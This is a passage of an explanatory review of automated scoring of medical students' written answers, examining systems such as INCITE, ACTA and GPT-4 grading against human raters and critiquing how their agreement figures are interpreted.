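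Yaneva and colleagues built a single model along the same lines, because the large combinations of models that win contests are too slow and costly for routine scoring. On the 178 cases where INCITE's F1 was 0.76, the new model reached 0.95 in deciding whether a finding was present, about the same as one annotator scored against another. Trained on only about 12 annotated notes per case, it still reached 0.94. It also marks the phrase behind each decision, which makes it more useful than INCITE for feedback, although nobody can fully explain how it chooses the phrase. Some of its errors are odd, such as taking "denies eating" undercooked food as evidence for "no change in diet", apparently because it matched the denial and not what the patient denied.

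Better detection removes much of the doubt about missed findings, but Yaneva and colleagues still want physicians to review borderline notes and all notes by examinees below the passing standard. They also say that checks for unfair effects on non-native English speakers must be finished before the system is used. INCITE's developers had reported a check for demographic bias but did not publish the results. Outsiders can use the corpus to test how well software finds a concept in a history, but they can't test data interpretation, because the release leaves out the diagnoses, or pass decisions, because it doesn't link notes written by the same examinee.

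## Diagnostic justification essays at Southern Illinois University

INCITE could score a note for its diagnoses but not for the argument supporting them. A model that predicts human marks from features of the whole text might do better, because physicians' marks partly reflect an essay's argument and the model could capture some of that. In 2014, Gierl, Latifi and Lai proposed this approach, already familiar from general essay tests, for medical education. They argued that such systems agree with human raters at least as well as the raters agree with each other, and recommended them for high-stakes scoring as well as feedback.

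How much that claim is worth depends on how well the raters agree, and on what they agree about.

### Write-in answers in the Canadian licensing examination

The Medical Council of Canada's qualifying examination included write-in questions about clinical decisions. One sample question was to list up to four possible causes of itching and a thick white discharge in a pregnant woman. Candidates could answer in English or French.

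Latifi (2014), in *Automated Essay Scoring Framework for a Multilingual Medical Licensing Examination*, built scorers for eight such questions, each scored as one mark or none. Two physicians had marked every answer separately and reviewed disagreements together until they agreed on a mark. The software recorded each answer's length and which sequences of one, two or three words it contained, ignoring sequences that occurred fewer than five times in the training set. Latifi trained three kinds of model on answers from 2011 and 2012 and tested them on answers from 2013. Testing on a later group of candidates is more demanding than holding back part of the same group, but the questions were the same, and the models could not mark the new questions that the examination adds at each sitting.

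A later journal article, *Using Automated Scoring to Evaluate Written Responses in English and French* (Latifi, Gierl and colleagues, 2015), covered six questions and 8,007 answers. The computer's mark matched the physicians' mark on 7,643 answers, or about 95%, which the article reports as 5.4% above the agreement between human markers. This implies that human markers agreed on about 90% of answers.

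The comparison favours the machine, assuming that the article used the settled marks described in the thesis. The human figure measures agreement between two individual markers, either of whom may have made mistakes, while the machine figure measures the computer's agreement with marks from which discussion had removed many mistakes. If two physicians err independently and agree 90% of the time, each matches the correct mark about 94.7% of the time. The computer therefore did well, but only about as well as one physician.

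The article's totals exactly match the thesis's results for one model, a decision tree, when questions 1 and 6 are left out. Those two questions had very few wrong answers in French, so a model had few examples of wrong answers to learn from. That would be a reasonable ground for dropping them, but they also show most clearly that a model can agree closely with physicians and still miss most wrong answers. On question 1 in French, the decision tree agreed with the physicians on 89.9% of answers, but the thesis's score counts imply that it gave the mark to 14 of the 16 answers the physicians had rejected. On question 6, another model agreed with the physicians on 97.1% of the French answers but caught none of the six wrong ones.

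The same counts imply that, even on the six remaining questions, the decision tree credited a larger share of the wrong answers in French (16%, or 35 of 215) than in English (about 7%, or 153 of 2,093). Most of the French errors came from a single question. The French models had only 144 to 254 training answers per question, against 827 to 1,269 in English. Latifi tried to get around this by translating the French answers with Google Translate and marking them with the English models. This raised the decision tree's kappa from 0.39 to 0.76 on question 6 but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.84 on question 5.

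By 2018 the Medical Council of Canada was preparing to use automated marking. Its *Exam marking goes high tech* (2018) describes about 50 residents marking for up to three days, and a simpler program that had already cut the work by 35% by grouping identical answers so that raters marked each wording once. In the Council's own trials, human and machine marks matched more than 90% of the time. The Council planned about a year of parallel marking before any switch, after which people would still check random answers and candidates close to the pass mark. It may no longer need automated marking, because the MCCQE Part I has consisted only of multiple-choice questions since April 2025, according to iatroX's *What MCQ banks cannot prepare you for in MCCQE Part I*, a vendor's guide for candidates.

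The Canadian questions suited this method because their answers were short lists, and a physician could say whether each was right. Raters can disagree about much more when they score a long argument.

### The essays and the rubric

At Southern Illinois University School of Medicine, students see standardized patients and then write an essay explaining how they reached a diagnosis. Cianciolo, LaVoie and Parker (2021), in *Machine scoring of medical students' written clinical reasoning*, trained software to score 700 of these essays. The essays covered two cases of abdominal pain and one each of chest pain, edema (swelling from fluid) and fever, with 132 to 148 essays per case.

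The software scored each essay from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on four criteria, and the total was the sum of these scores. The criteria were the range of diagnoses considered, the recognition and use of findings, the choice of tests, and the diagnostic thought process. For thought process, an excellent essay is "a thorough, yet coherent and concise argument justifying the preferred diagnosis", and links each finding to the diagnoses it makes more or less likely. In a poor essay, "findings are listed with mostly superficial analysis", or the student argues in a circle by treating a preference for one diagnosis as evidence against the others.

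In the chest pain case from the rubric's sample essays, a 45-year-old smoker with diabetes has had pain on exertion for two weeks. The student who earned the top score for thought process considers a blood clot in the lung, gives the reasons against it (no period of immobility, no pain on breathing), judges the probability low and orders a blood test to confirm. The student with the lowest score lists diagnoses and says that normal test results ruled them out.

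Two sample essays rated excellent on different criteria conclude that the man has stable angina, while the sample rated excellent for thought process concludes that he has unstable angina. A student could score well on a criterion without reaching a particular diagnosis. The rubric is therefore better suited to assessing reasoning than INCITE's list of expected diagnoses, but it is much harder for software to apply.

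Cianciolo and colleagues used semantic measures, which capture how a text's words and sentences relate in meaning, along with features such as readability. A well-known technique of this kind is latent semantic analysis. A program counts how often each word occurs in each passage of a large collection of text, then compresses the table of counts so that words found in similar contexts get similar coordinates. "Dyspnea" and "breathlessness" end up close together even if they never occur in the same passage. The program can then place any piece of text in the same space and measure how near it is to another. It can estimate the quality of an essay's content by comparing the essay with good ones, and its coherence by comparing each sentence with the next.

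LaVoie had used the technique before on a test of creative thinking. *Using Latent Semantic Analysis to Score Short Answer Constructed Responses* reports that its scores on that test correlated at 0.94 with those of human raters. The technique performed less well in *Supporting comprehension*, a study of practice tests, where scores based on the overlap between students' explanations of a text and a model answer correlated at 0.44 with hand scores. The basic technique also ignores word order and handles negation poorly. It represents "The troponin was normal, so a heart attack is unlikely" almost identically to the same sentence ending in "likely", although the second version is a dangerous mistake.

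Length may matter too. The sample essay with the excellent thought process has about 460 words and the poor one about 160, so a program that only counted words would rank them correctly. Some of the difference in length is legitimate, because a student who weighs six diagnoses needs more space than one who weighs two. For range of diagnoses, however, the competent sample is longer than the excellent one.

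### Whose judgment the machine learned

For the research, senior medical students scored the essays with the refined four-criterion rubric, and their scores were used to train the software. Faculty members had already rated the essays to grade the students who wrote them, using an older rubric with three criteria and no score for the choice of tests. An appendix to the study compares the two groups' total scores.

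| Case | Student with student | Faculty with faculty (two years) | Student with faculty | Mean score from students | Mean score from faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain 1 | 0.97 | 0.31, 0.36 | 0.53 | 61.8% | 78.3% |
| Abdominal pain 2 | 0.97 | 0.37, 0.61 | 0.53 | 63.4% | 78.4% |
| Chest pain | 0.97 | 0.44, 0.65 | 0.60 | 66.3% | 79.4% |
| Edema | 0.97 | 0.82, 0.39 | 0.47 | 69.7% | 77.1% |
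| Fever | 0.96 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.69 | 58.5% | 71.9% |

The first three columns of figures are correlations. Faculty agreement has two values per case because each case had a different author each year. For the edema case, agreement was 0.82 in one year and 0.39 in the other, so it seems to depend heavily on who is rating.

The student raters' correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 are unusually high for essays of this kind. Training software on consistent scores makes sense, because much of what it learned from faculty ratings would have been noise. The project's federal grant record, reproduced by Grantome, lists more reliable human scoring as its first aim, ahead of the scoring algorithms and a commercial product.

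But two raters can agree almost perfectly and both be wrong in the same way. If the student raters all gave more credit to long essays, or to essays that used the right vocabulary, their scores would still correlate at 0.97 and the software would learn the same bias. Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of essays, but a shared bias remains and becomes part of the standard the software is trained to match. The Center for Assessment argues that because machine scores depend on human ones, the human scores need explicit validity evidence of their own. ETS (2013) noted that little had been published on how raters think as they score, and warned that this could undermine confidence in machine scores built to emulate their ratings.

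The machine learned to reproduce the way a small group of senior students applied a new rubric. It learned the judgment of experienced physicians only as far as the rubric and its sample essays conveyed it. This isn't necessarily a defect. As Daniel and colleagues found for short answers, a specific rubric can let raters without medical degrees come close to physicians' scores. The student raters' correlations with faculty, from 0.47 to 0.69, are much lower than the 0.87 found there. Some of the gap comes from the unreliable faculty ratings, and some from differences between the students' and faculty's rubrics. A quarter of the students' total was for choice of tests, which the faculty had not scored.

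The students also graded much more harshly than the faculty. On the first abdominal pain case, the average score they gave was 16.5 percentage points lower. If the pass mark were 60% and both sets of scores followed a bell curve, about 5% of the essays would fail under the faculty's scores and about 45% under the students'. A school that replaced faculty ratings with scores from software trained on the students' ratings would have to set a new pass mark.

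### Two different figures for faculty agreement

In the study's best-known result, as summarised in *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning* (Deschênes, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), machine scores correlated with faculty ratings at 0.28 to 0.53, while faculty ratings correlated with each other at only 0.13 to 0.33. The machine therefore appears to agree with faculty more closely than faculty agree with each other.

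The appendix does not support that reading. It reports correlations of 0.31 to 0.82 between two faculty members' ratings of the same case in the same year. The average of the ten values is 0.53, the top of the machine's range. The lower faculty range, 0.13 to 0.33, can hardly be the same measure. It most likely compares the faculty ratings that a student received on different cases, such as chest pain and fever. It could also come from ratings on single criteria, which would be less reliable than totals.

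If the lower range compares different cases, the comparison is unfair. A student's reasoning varies from case to case, so even a perfectly consistent professor would give the same student different ratings on chest pain and fever. The machine's agreement with a professor on an essay should be compared with a second professor's agreement with the first on the same essay. By that standard, the machine generally agreed with faculty less than either another faculty member or the student raters did.

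Even in a fair comparison, a machine can agree with professors more than they agree with each other without having better judgment than any of them. If professors' ratings of the same essays correlated at 0.33, a machine that captured only what they had in common, with no random error of its own, would correlate with each of them at about 0.57, the square root of 0.33. *AI-simulated clinical consultations* found the same pattern with a language model as examiner. The mean kappa was 0.39 between the model and individual clinicians, against 0.33 between clinicians. The candidate in that experiment was another AI system, and the model still had difficulty where the consultation called for stricter marking.

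Machine scores were also less case-specific than faculty ratings, meaning that a student's machine scores varied less from one case to another. A school using them would therefore need fewer cases to rank students dependably. Machine scores may be less case-specific partly because the machine adds no random error of its own. If students' true scores on two cases correlate at 0.50, faculty ratings with a reliability of 0.50 would correlate at 0.25 between the cases, while scores from a perfectly repeatable machine would correlate at 0.50.

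A less welcome explanation for the stable scores is that the software gives weight to writing habits. A student may know much more about chest pain than about fever, but the student's sentence structure, typing speed and essay length probably change little between the two. Comparing the machine scores with the student raters' scores can separate the explanations, because both sets of scores contain hardly any rater error. If the machine scores are more stable across cases, the additional stability must come from something the machine rewards and the raters don't.

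### Knowledge, cognition and communication

Agreement with raters shows little about what a score measures, so Cianciolo and colleagues also compared the machine scores with other measures of the same students. The 2014 *Standards* call this kind of evidence "relations to other variables." If essay scores reflect clinical reasoning, students who know more medicine and do better on other tests of clinical thinking should tend to score higher, though the links need not be strong. *Gathering Validity Evidence on an Internal Medicine Clerkship Multistep Exam* (2021) evaluated a multistep reasoning examination. Its scores correlated at 0.26 with the licensing result based mainly on patient notes, and they added only 4% to the variation explained by two existing tests.

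In the Southern Illinois study, machine scores and faculty ratings were similarly related to medical knowledge and to clinical cognition, but machine scores were more strongly related to clinical communication skill.

Cianciolo and colleagues treat this as a possible strength, and there is a good argument for that. Physicians have to explain their reasoning to colleagues in handovers and referrals, and a correct diagnosis is of limited use if nobody can follow the reasoning behind it. The rubric also asks for a coherent and concise argument. Deschênes and colleagues go further and describe putting a patient's story into precise medical terms as part of reasoning itself. Research since the 1990s has linked scattered or sparse accounts of a case to missing or poorly organised knowledge. On that view, software that measures coherence measures a result of good reasoning.

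The opposite argument is that semantic measures capture vocabulary and the flow between sentences much more directly than whether a finding supports a conclusion. Scores built from them could easily favour fluent writers, regardless of how well they reason. A student who reasons well but writes in a second language, or in the abbreviations used on a busy ward, would then lose marks for something the essay isn't meant to test.

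The results give some support to this second view. If the machine were measuring the same thing as the faculty with less random error, its correlations with all three outside measures should have been proportionally stronger than those of the faculty ratings. Only the correlation with communication was clearly stronger. The machine scores therefore seem to reflect communication more than the faculty ratings did, though the difference between two correlations in a single school could be partly chance. The extra weight on communication would do little harm in feedback on a practice essay, particularly if the feedback named communication as one of the things scored. But a school that wanted to report a score as clinical reasoning and fail students on it would first have to show that the score doesn't drop when a sound argument is written in plainer or clumsier English.

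### Correcting for unreliable scores

Measurement specialists have a standard formula for estimating how strongly two measures would correlate if neither contained random error. Random error weakens, or attenuates, an observed correlation, so the formula is called the correction for attenuation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

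Suppose machine scores and faculty ratings correlate at 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.90 for the machine scores and 0.50 for the faculty ratings. The product of the reliabilities is 0.45, and its square root is about 0.67. Dividing 0.60 by 0.67 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.89, so the stable parts of the two sets of scores are very closely related even though the observed correlation is moderate.

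In the appendix, the student raters' correlations with faculty were similar on the first abdominal pain case (0.53) and edema (0.47), but the faculty were far less reliable on abdominal pain. With the average of the two years' faculty correlations as the reliability, the formula gives corrected correlations of about 0.93 for abdominal pain and 0.61 for edema. (If the appendix compared averages of two raters on each side, they would be nearer 0.75 and 0.55.) Most of the disagreement between students and faculty on abdominal pain could therefore be noise, while on edema the two groups seem to have valued different things, a disagreement that more raters would not remove.

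The corrected correlation depends on which estimate of faculty reliability is used. Dividing the machine's highest correlation with faculty, 0.53, by the square root of the lowest faculty agreement in the appendix, 0.31, gives 0.95, even if the machine is treated as perfectly reliable. Using the highest faculty agreement, 0.82, gives 0.59. Using 0.13, the bottom of the other faculty range, would give 1.47, which is impossible for a correlation. A developer who can choose among these figures can therefore make the same software look almost perfect or mediocre.

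A corrected correlation of 0.89 also doesn't show which quality the two measures share. If professors and software both scored essays only on length, the professors erratically (reliability 0.50) and the software consistently (0.90), their scores would correlate at about 0.67. The correction would raise that to 1.00, although neither had measured reasoning. Reasoning, general medical knowledge and fluent prose could each produce the same figure, and they tend to occur in the same students. To separate them, researchers would have to change one while holding the others constant. For example, they could reverse the inferences in a well-written essay, keep its length and vocabulary the same, and see whether the score falls.

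## Short answers in the NBME medicine examination

Professors can usually agree on whether a one-phrase diagnosis is right, even when they disagree about the quality of a diagnostic essay. The NBME tested machine marking on one-phrase answers in its internal medicine examination, which medical schools across the US and Canada give at the end of the course. The result typically counts towards a student's grade or whether they pass.

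Between August 2018 and July 2019, each student who took the examination answered 106 scored multiple-choice questions and four experimental questions. Two of the experimental questions were multiple choice, and two asked for a typed answer of up to 60 characters. Students knew that short-answer questions might appear but didn't know that these wouldn't count, so they had good reason to try. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the full dataset as 36,735 answers to 71 questions from 24,235 students.

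*Automated Prediction of Examinee Proficiency from Short-Answer Questions* (Ha, Yaneva and colleagues, 2020) includes a practice question in the same format as the live questions, which are secret. A healthy man of 26 has had tingling in his fingers and toes for three days, and his legs are getting weaker. He had a respiratory infection two weeks ago, and this morning he couldn't get out of bed. His limbs are weak, especially towards the hands and feet, and his tendon reflexes are absent. The question is "What is the most likely diagnosis?", and the accepted answers include "Guillain-Barré syndrome" and "acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy". The instructions told students to be as specific as possible and to give no rationale, so an answer shows whether a student reached the diagnosis but not the reasoning behind it.

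### Where the human marks came from

The 71 questions came from a pool of 150 multiple-choice questions. Ha and colleagues removed 30 that would have needed a longer answer, then others that a physician found too hard without the options, which left 100. Three physicians then read a sample of the students' answers and rejected 29 of the questions as too ambiguous, according to Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*. "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" is clear when a list of five laboratory tests follows it, but without the list a student can't tell whether the examiners want a blood test, a scan or a more careful history.

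The physicians wrote a rubric for each remaining question, and two nurse practitioners and two physician assistants each marked every answer right or wrong. If all four agreed, their mark was final. Otherwise, the physicians decided. Any two of the four markers agreed on about 98% of all answers, or 95% when each distinct wording is counted only once.

### How ACTA marks an answer

Suen, Yaneva and colleagues (2023) introduced ACTA (Analysis of Clinical Text for Assessment), which scores answers by similarity, so it needs a good measure of how much two answers resemble each other. Spelling is a poor measure. For an illness that began three days ago, the correct answer "acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy" is spelled almost the same as the wrong answer "chronic immune-mediated polyneuropathy", but nothing like "Guillain-Barré syndrome", which is also correct.

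ACTA therefore compares meanings. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that act as coordinates. Phrases with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The similarity of two embeddings is measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way.

General text taught the model which phrases tend to mean the same, but not which differences cost a mark. The developers taught it that by contrastive learning. They paired every marked answer with every other answer to the same question and labelled the pair 1 if both had the same mark and 0 if not. With d standing for distance (1 minus the similarity), training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

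loss = label × d² + (1 − label) × max(0, 0.5 − d)²

Suppose the two accepted answers to the practice question start at a distance of 0.6. Their label is 1, so the loss is 0.36, and training pulls them together. The acute and chronic polyneuropathies might start only 0.1 apart. Their label is 0, the loss is (0.5 − 0.1)², or 0.16, and training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 0.5, where the loss becomes zero. (The starting distances are invented.)

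Training also pulls two wrong answers together, because they have the same mark. If students wrongly answered "stroke" and "botulism", training would pull these together, although they have little in common medically. After training, closeness reflects whether two answers are likely to get the same mark more than whether they mean the same thing.

ACTA compares each new answer with every marked answer to that question. If the highest similarity is at least 0.95, the new answer gets the mark of its closest match. Otherwise, a person marks it. An examiner can look up the match behind any machine mark, so each mark is much easier to check than one from most neural scorers.

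### Fewer answers to read, more wrong marks

Suen and colleagues evaluated ACTA using 12,508 answers to the 71 questions. They trained it on the earliest answers and tested it on the last fifth, about 2,500, as an examination board would have to do if it switched from human to machine marking during the year. They also ran the system without contrastive learning.

| Share of answers used for training | Marked answers per question (about) | F1, tuned | Sent to people, tuned | F1, untuned | Sent to people, untuned |
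|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 | 0.991 | 734 (29%) | 0.999 | 970 (39%) |
| 40% | 70 | 0.991 | 497 (20%) | 0.999 | 835 (33%) |
| 60% | 106 | 0.978 | 274 (11%) | 0.999 | 743 (30%) |
| 80% | 141 | 0.972 | 172 (7%) | 0.997 | 684 (27%) |

The F1 scores cover only the answers the machine marked. On the same test, INCITE had a lower F1, about 0.88 to 0.90, and left more answers for people to mark, at least 711.

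More training data greatly reduced the number of answers that people had to read, but F1 went down. The likely reason is that the tuned system found matches for harder answers, which it had previously left to people. F1 makes the cost look smaller than it is, because it ignores wrong answers that the machine correctly rejects. The number of wrong marks is easy to recover:

wrong marks = 2 × right answers credited × (1/F1 − 1)

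About two-thirds of the test answers were right. If that also holds for the answers the machine marked, the tuned system with the most training data gave nearly 90 wrong marks in about 2,330, or close to 4%, and the untuned system gave about 7 in 1,820. Tuning saved people from reading 512 answers but added roughly 80 wrong marks, about one for every six answers saved. Suen and colleagues present the tuned system as the better one, and for practice tests it is. An examiner deciding who passes might well prefer to have people read the extra answers.

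The similarity threshold identifies the answers that the machine is more likely to mark wrongly. With the smallest training set, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.65 left almost no answers for people to read, and F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.95. By the same arithmetic, the machine would have wrongly marked about one in five of the answers held back at 0.95, compared with about one in a hundred of the others. Texas routes answers in a similar way in its school tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* found that the scoring engine performed badly on the answers it flagged as low-confidence, so sending them to people was justified there too.

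### Why agreement is so high

In the larger dataset, Clauser and colleagues (2024) found that machine and human marks agreed on 97% to 99% of answers, depending on factors such as the size of the training sample. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues report an F1 of about 0.98. Chance explains little of this agreement, since Cohen's kappa is about 0.96 when agreement is 98%. A scorer that accepted every answer would agree with the human marks about 65% of the time and reach an F1 of 0.79.

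These figures put ACTA close to one trained human marker, though not clearly ahead. As with the Canadian markers, agreement between two people understates how often each is right. If their errors are independent and the settled marks are correct, two markers who agree on 98% of answers are each wrong on only about 1%. A machine that matches the settled marks on 98% is therefore wrong about twice as often as a single marker, and one that matches on 99% is about as accurate.

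Much of the success is due to the simplicity of the task. Of the 12,508 answers in the first test, only 5,696 were distinct, so more than half repeated another answer exactly. Scoring those takes little more than looking up the mark. Most of the remaining answers are probably variants of a few common ones, with a misspelling, an abbreviation or a different word order. Each answer contains one claim, which is right or wrong, and the examiners had already dropped questions where physicians couldn't agree on which answers to accept.

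Unlike short answers, essays by different students are hardly ever the same, so a new essay usually has no near-duplicate whose mark the machine could copy. A single embedding would also have to represent every finding, every diagnosis and the links between them, so an essay that links the right findings to the wrong diagnoses could have nearly the same embedding as one that links them correctly. Ha and colleagues warn that matching may not work as well on longer answers. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) tested machine marking on longer biology answers and found weaker agreement with human raters on answers that were partly correct. The NBME's one-phrase questions have no partly correct category, but most student essays on a difficult case would be partly correct.

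ACTA's other test set came from NBME's *SHARP (SHort Answer, Rationale Provision)*, a two-step format for assessing clinical reasoning in which students give a short answer and then a rationale for it. Suen and colleagues had 7,788 short answers from 177 fourth-year students, who each answered 44 questions. After training on 142 students' answers, ACTA reached an F1 of 0.982 and left only 44 of about 1,500 test answers for people to mark. The test did not include the rationales, which come much closer to what the Southern Illinois essays were meant to measure.

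### From wrong marks to wrong decisions

Examiners make decisions about students, and each student writes many answers. NBME's *AI in Assessment Executive Summary* (2024) gives the example of 1,000 examinees answering 20 open-ended questions each, which produces 20,000 answers. At an error rate of 2%, 400 of those answers get the wrong mark. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 of a student's marks are right is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. About 332 of the 1,000 students therefore get at least one wrong mark, and about 60 get two or more.

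Most of these errors don't affect whether a student passes, because most students are not near the pass mark. If the pass mark were 12 out of 20, a student with 15 right answers would fail only if the machine wrongly took away at least four more marks than it wrongly gave, which would happen to about one such student in 6,000. A student with exactly 12 right answers could fail because the machine missed one of them. About 19% of those students would fail, and about 14% of students with 11 right answers would pass. If 50 of the 1,000 students had 12 right answers and 40 had 11, about nine would wrongly fail and five would wrongly pass. An error rate of 2% per answer would therefore cause about 14 wrong decisions, nearly all for students within one mark of passing.

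Suen and colleagues intend human experts to review students who score near or below the passing standard, and the arithmetic supports this plan. If people reread all the answers of students with machine scores of 13 or less, they would catch all nine wrongful fails. A student with 11 right answers would go unreviewed only if machine errors added a net three or more marks, which would happen about once in 2,000 cases.

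These calculations assume that errors are independent, and they probably aren't. A student who always writes in unusual abbreviations may lose marks on question after question. The same 400 wrong marks could then fall on 100 students, four each, and a student with 15 right answers could fail. If an answer is marked wrongly in the training data, everyone who gives that answer gets the same wrong mark. Error rates can also differ a lot between questions, and Suen and colleagues suggest a stricter similarity threshold for questions with more errors.

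The main dataset can't show how errors cluster within a student, because each student wrote only two experimental short answers, and some of those were to questions that the physicians rejected. The smaller dataset could show this, because it has 44 answers per student. An examination board would learn more about the risk to its candidates from a count of wrong marks per student in that set than from a more precise agreement figure.

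Reviewing only students near or below the pass mark also means that no one reads the high-scoring answers. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues found that ACTA can mark answers correct even when the writer lacked the required knowledge, and that retraining it made this error less common.

### Whether a typed answer measures something more

Accurate marking would matter little if typed answers measured only what multiple choice already measures more cheaply. Mee and colleagues tested this with the same examination. They gave each question at random to some students as multiple choice and to others as a short answer, and no student saw both versions. In earlier comparisons, students usually saw the same question twice or took part as volunteers with nothing at stake.

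| | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of students answering correctly | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Average discrimination | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Average time per question | 83 seconds | 105 seconds |

Discrimination here is the correlation between the mark on a question and the student's proficiency on the scored part of the examination.

The short answers were clearly harder, and lucky guessing explains very little of the difference. If many students had guessed blindly, their choices would have been spread over all the options, but on average only 1% chose the least popular one. It is more likely that the options cued students to the correct answer. Students also took 22 seconds longer on the short answers, which suggests they thought more, since a medical student doesn't need that long to type 60 characters.

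Some of the added difficulty had nothing to do with medicine. One question asked for the most appropriate next step in diagnosis, and the right answer was that no further testing was needed. Students who saw that option had to consider it, but in the short-answer version many would assume that the examiners wanted a test. The score on such a question partly reflects how well a student guesses what the examiners want, which is construct-irrelevant variance. Six of the 71 questions performed badly enough as short answers to be excluded under normal quality rules, although all had passed those rules as multiple choice.

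Thirteen questions were easier as short answers. Earlier researchers had suggested that this happens when one wrong option is especially tempting, but Mee and colleagues found no clear pattern to support that.

The nearly equal discrimination is harder to interpret because the proficiency estimate came entirely from multiple-choice questions. Mee and colleagues take it as a sign that the two formats measure similar, perhaps identical, abilities. But if short answers also measured an ability to recall a diagnosis unprompted, and multiple choice did not, that ability would not raise the correlation between short-answer scores and the proficiency estimate, and might lower it. The experiment shows that short answers measure what the rest of the test measures about as well as multiple choice does. It could not have detected a distinct advantage of short answers, which would require a different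 measure, such as diagnostic accuracy with patients.

Even the tiny lead of the short answers may come from their difficulty. Questions separate students best when about half get them right, and in the study's simulations, a shift in difficulty from 0.80 to 0.65 was enough to produce a difference of this size. The extra time then cancels the benefit. At 20 UK medical schools, Sam and colleagues had found a reliability of 0.69 for a multiple-choice test and 0.73 for its short-answer twin. In the time the short answers take, students could answer about 1.27 times as many multiple-choice questions. The standard formula for a test k times as long, with r as the original reliability, is

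new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.69 and k = 1.27, this gives 0.74, slightly higher than the figure for the short-answer test. An examination board that wants only a dependable ranking of its students therefore has no reason to switch to short answers. The case for them depends on the board wanting students to produce the diagnosis themselves, as they would have to with a patient.

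### Scoring answers by the students who give them

Ha and colleagues tried a more radical approach to the same data, with no human marks at all. They first estimated each student's proficiency from the 106 scored questions, using the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the student's proficiency β and the question's difficulty δ:

P(right) = e^(β − δ) / (1 + e^(β − δ))

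A student whose proficiency is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly. The researchers then trained a regression to predict proficiency from the difference between the embeddings of a student's short answer and the official answer, and used the prediction as the score. Answers typical of strong students therefore got higher scores than answers typical of weak students, whether or not anyone had judged them correct.

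On answers from the second half of the year, the sum of a student's two predicted scores correlated with proficiency at 0.316, compared with 0.261 for the sum of the marks on two multiple-choice questions. Ha and colleagues conclude that short answers scored in this way can add more to measuring proficiency than the same questions in multiple-choice form.

The comparison is uneven because the short-answer scores were fitted to predict proficiency, while multiple-choice answers are marked right or wrong. A graded score can also distinguish a nearly correct answer from a wild guess. The researchers did not compare the method with human marking of the same short answers, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from the typed answers rather than the fitting.

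The larger problem is that such a score may predict well how a student does on the rest of the test, but it isn't a mark for the answer. If strong students usually write "GBS" and weaker ones "Guillain-Barré syndrome", the abbreviation could score higher even though both are right. A student who appealed would learn that the answer was correct but that people who phrase it that way tend to do worse on the rest of the test. Any habit of wording that goes with high scores could earn credit like this. And since the target is proficiency on multiple-choice questions, the scores would reflect what the short answers share with those questions more than anything they add. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are hard to interpret, which matters in high-stakes examinations, and call their findings preliminary. The method seems better suited to finding questions that need review than to marking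 students.

### Synthetic answers as training data

ACTA still needs people to mark dozens of answers to each new question before it can mark answers itself. Developers could reduce that work by having a language model write some of the training answers. Rezayi, Ha and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automated Scoring of Communication Skills in Physician-Patient Interaction*, though on spoken answers, which are longer and more varied. Medical students watched a short video of a patient and responded aloud for up to a minute. A later version of ACTA then had to detect behaviours in the transcripts, such as praising a patient's efforts to lose weight. This version finds the relevant phrase in a text, as in Yaneva and colleagues' work on patient notes, instead of copying the mark of the most similar answer.

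| Training data | Average F1, eight cases |
|---|---|
| None (assume that every behaviour is present) | 0.723 |
| 50 synthetic answers | 0.757 |
| 15 real answers | 0.793 |
| 5 real and 50 synthetic answers | 0.820 |
| 15 real and 50 synthetic answers | 0.878 |

Real answers are counted per case and synthetic ones per behaviour. Training on synthetic answers alone was barely better than no training, but adding them to a few real ones helped a good deal in some cases. In one case they raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.86, while in two others they made practically no difference. With all the real annotations, the system reached an F1 of 0.92 to 0.94, and language models prompted with a handful of examples came close.

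The annotators may have made some of the remaining errors. Three people reviewed 35 behaviours that the software had apparently missed and decided that it had been right about almost half of them. Such disputes should be rarer over one-phrase diagnoses, so synthetic answers might work better there, but Rezayi and colleagues did not test that. A language model can easily produce twenty ways to write "Guillain-Barré syndrome", but it may be less good at predicting real students' odd wordings and particular misunderstandings, which a scorer is most likely to get wrong. Rezayi and colleagues hold that developers will always need real, human-marked answers to evaluate a scorer, however they train it.

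## First-pass grading of student notes at UT Southwestern

A language model that can apply a rubric from written instructions needs no marked answers to learn from. An earlier system that needed them shows roughly how much work this saves. In *Automated Patient Note Grading*, Bond, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to score patient notes from a graduation competency examination. For each new case, faculty marked the relevant phrases in ten notes, and the developers tuned the network on those. They then compared its scores with human scores on 20 notes per case. Mean kappa between the network's scores and human scores on single rubric items was 0.83, both for faculty (four cases) and for non-faculty raters (two cases).

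Tuning took about $928 of faculty time, apparently for all four cases, or $232 a case. Training and supervising non-faculty raters for four cases cost about $1,856. Prompting a language model instead of tuning one saves the $232 a case and the wait for faculty to mark notes. But a school would still need the other 20 notes per case, twice as many as tuning used, which Bond and colleagues used to check the scores. A school that stops reading notes because they are no longer needed for tuning saves more money but has no evidence for its scores.

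### The first session

In fall 2023, UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score student notes in a live examination. *Rubrics to Prompts* (Jamieson, 2024) describes this as the first successful deployment of its kind. The examination had ten stations, and 245 students who had not yet started their clinical placements wrote a note after each one. The prompt gave GPT-4 the rubric but no scored examples (zero-shot prompting), and people then reviewed some of the results. Students got their scores in days instead of weeks.

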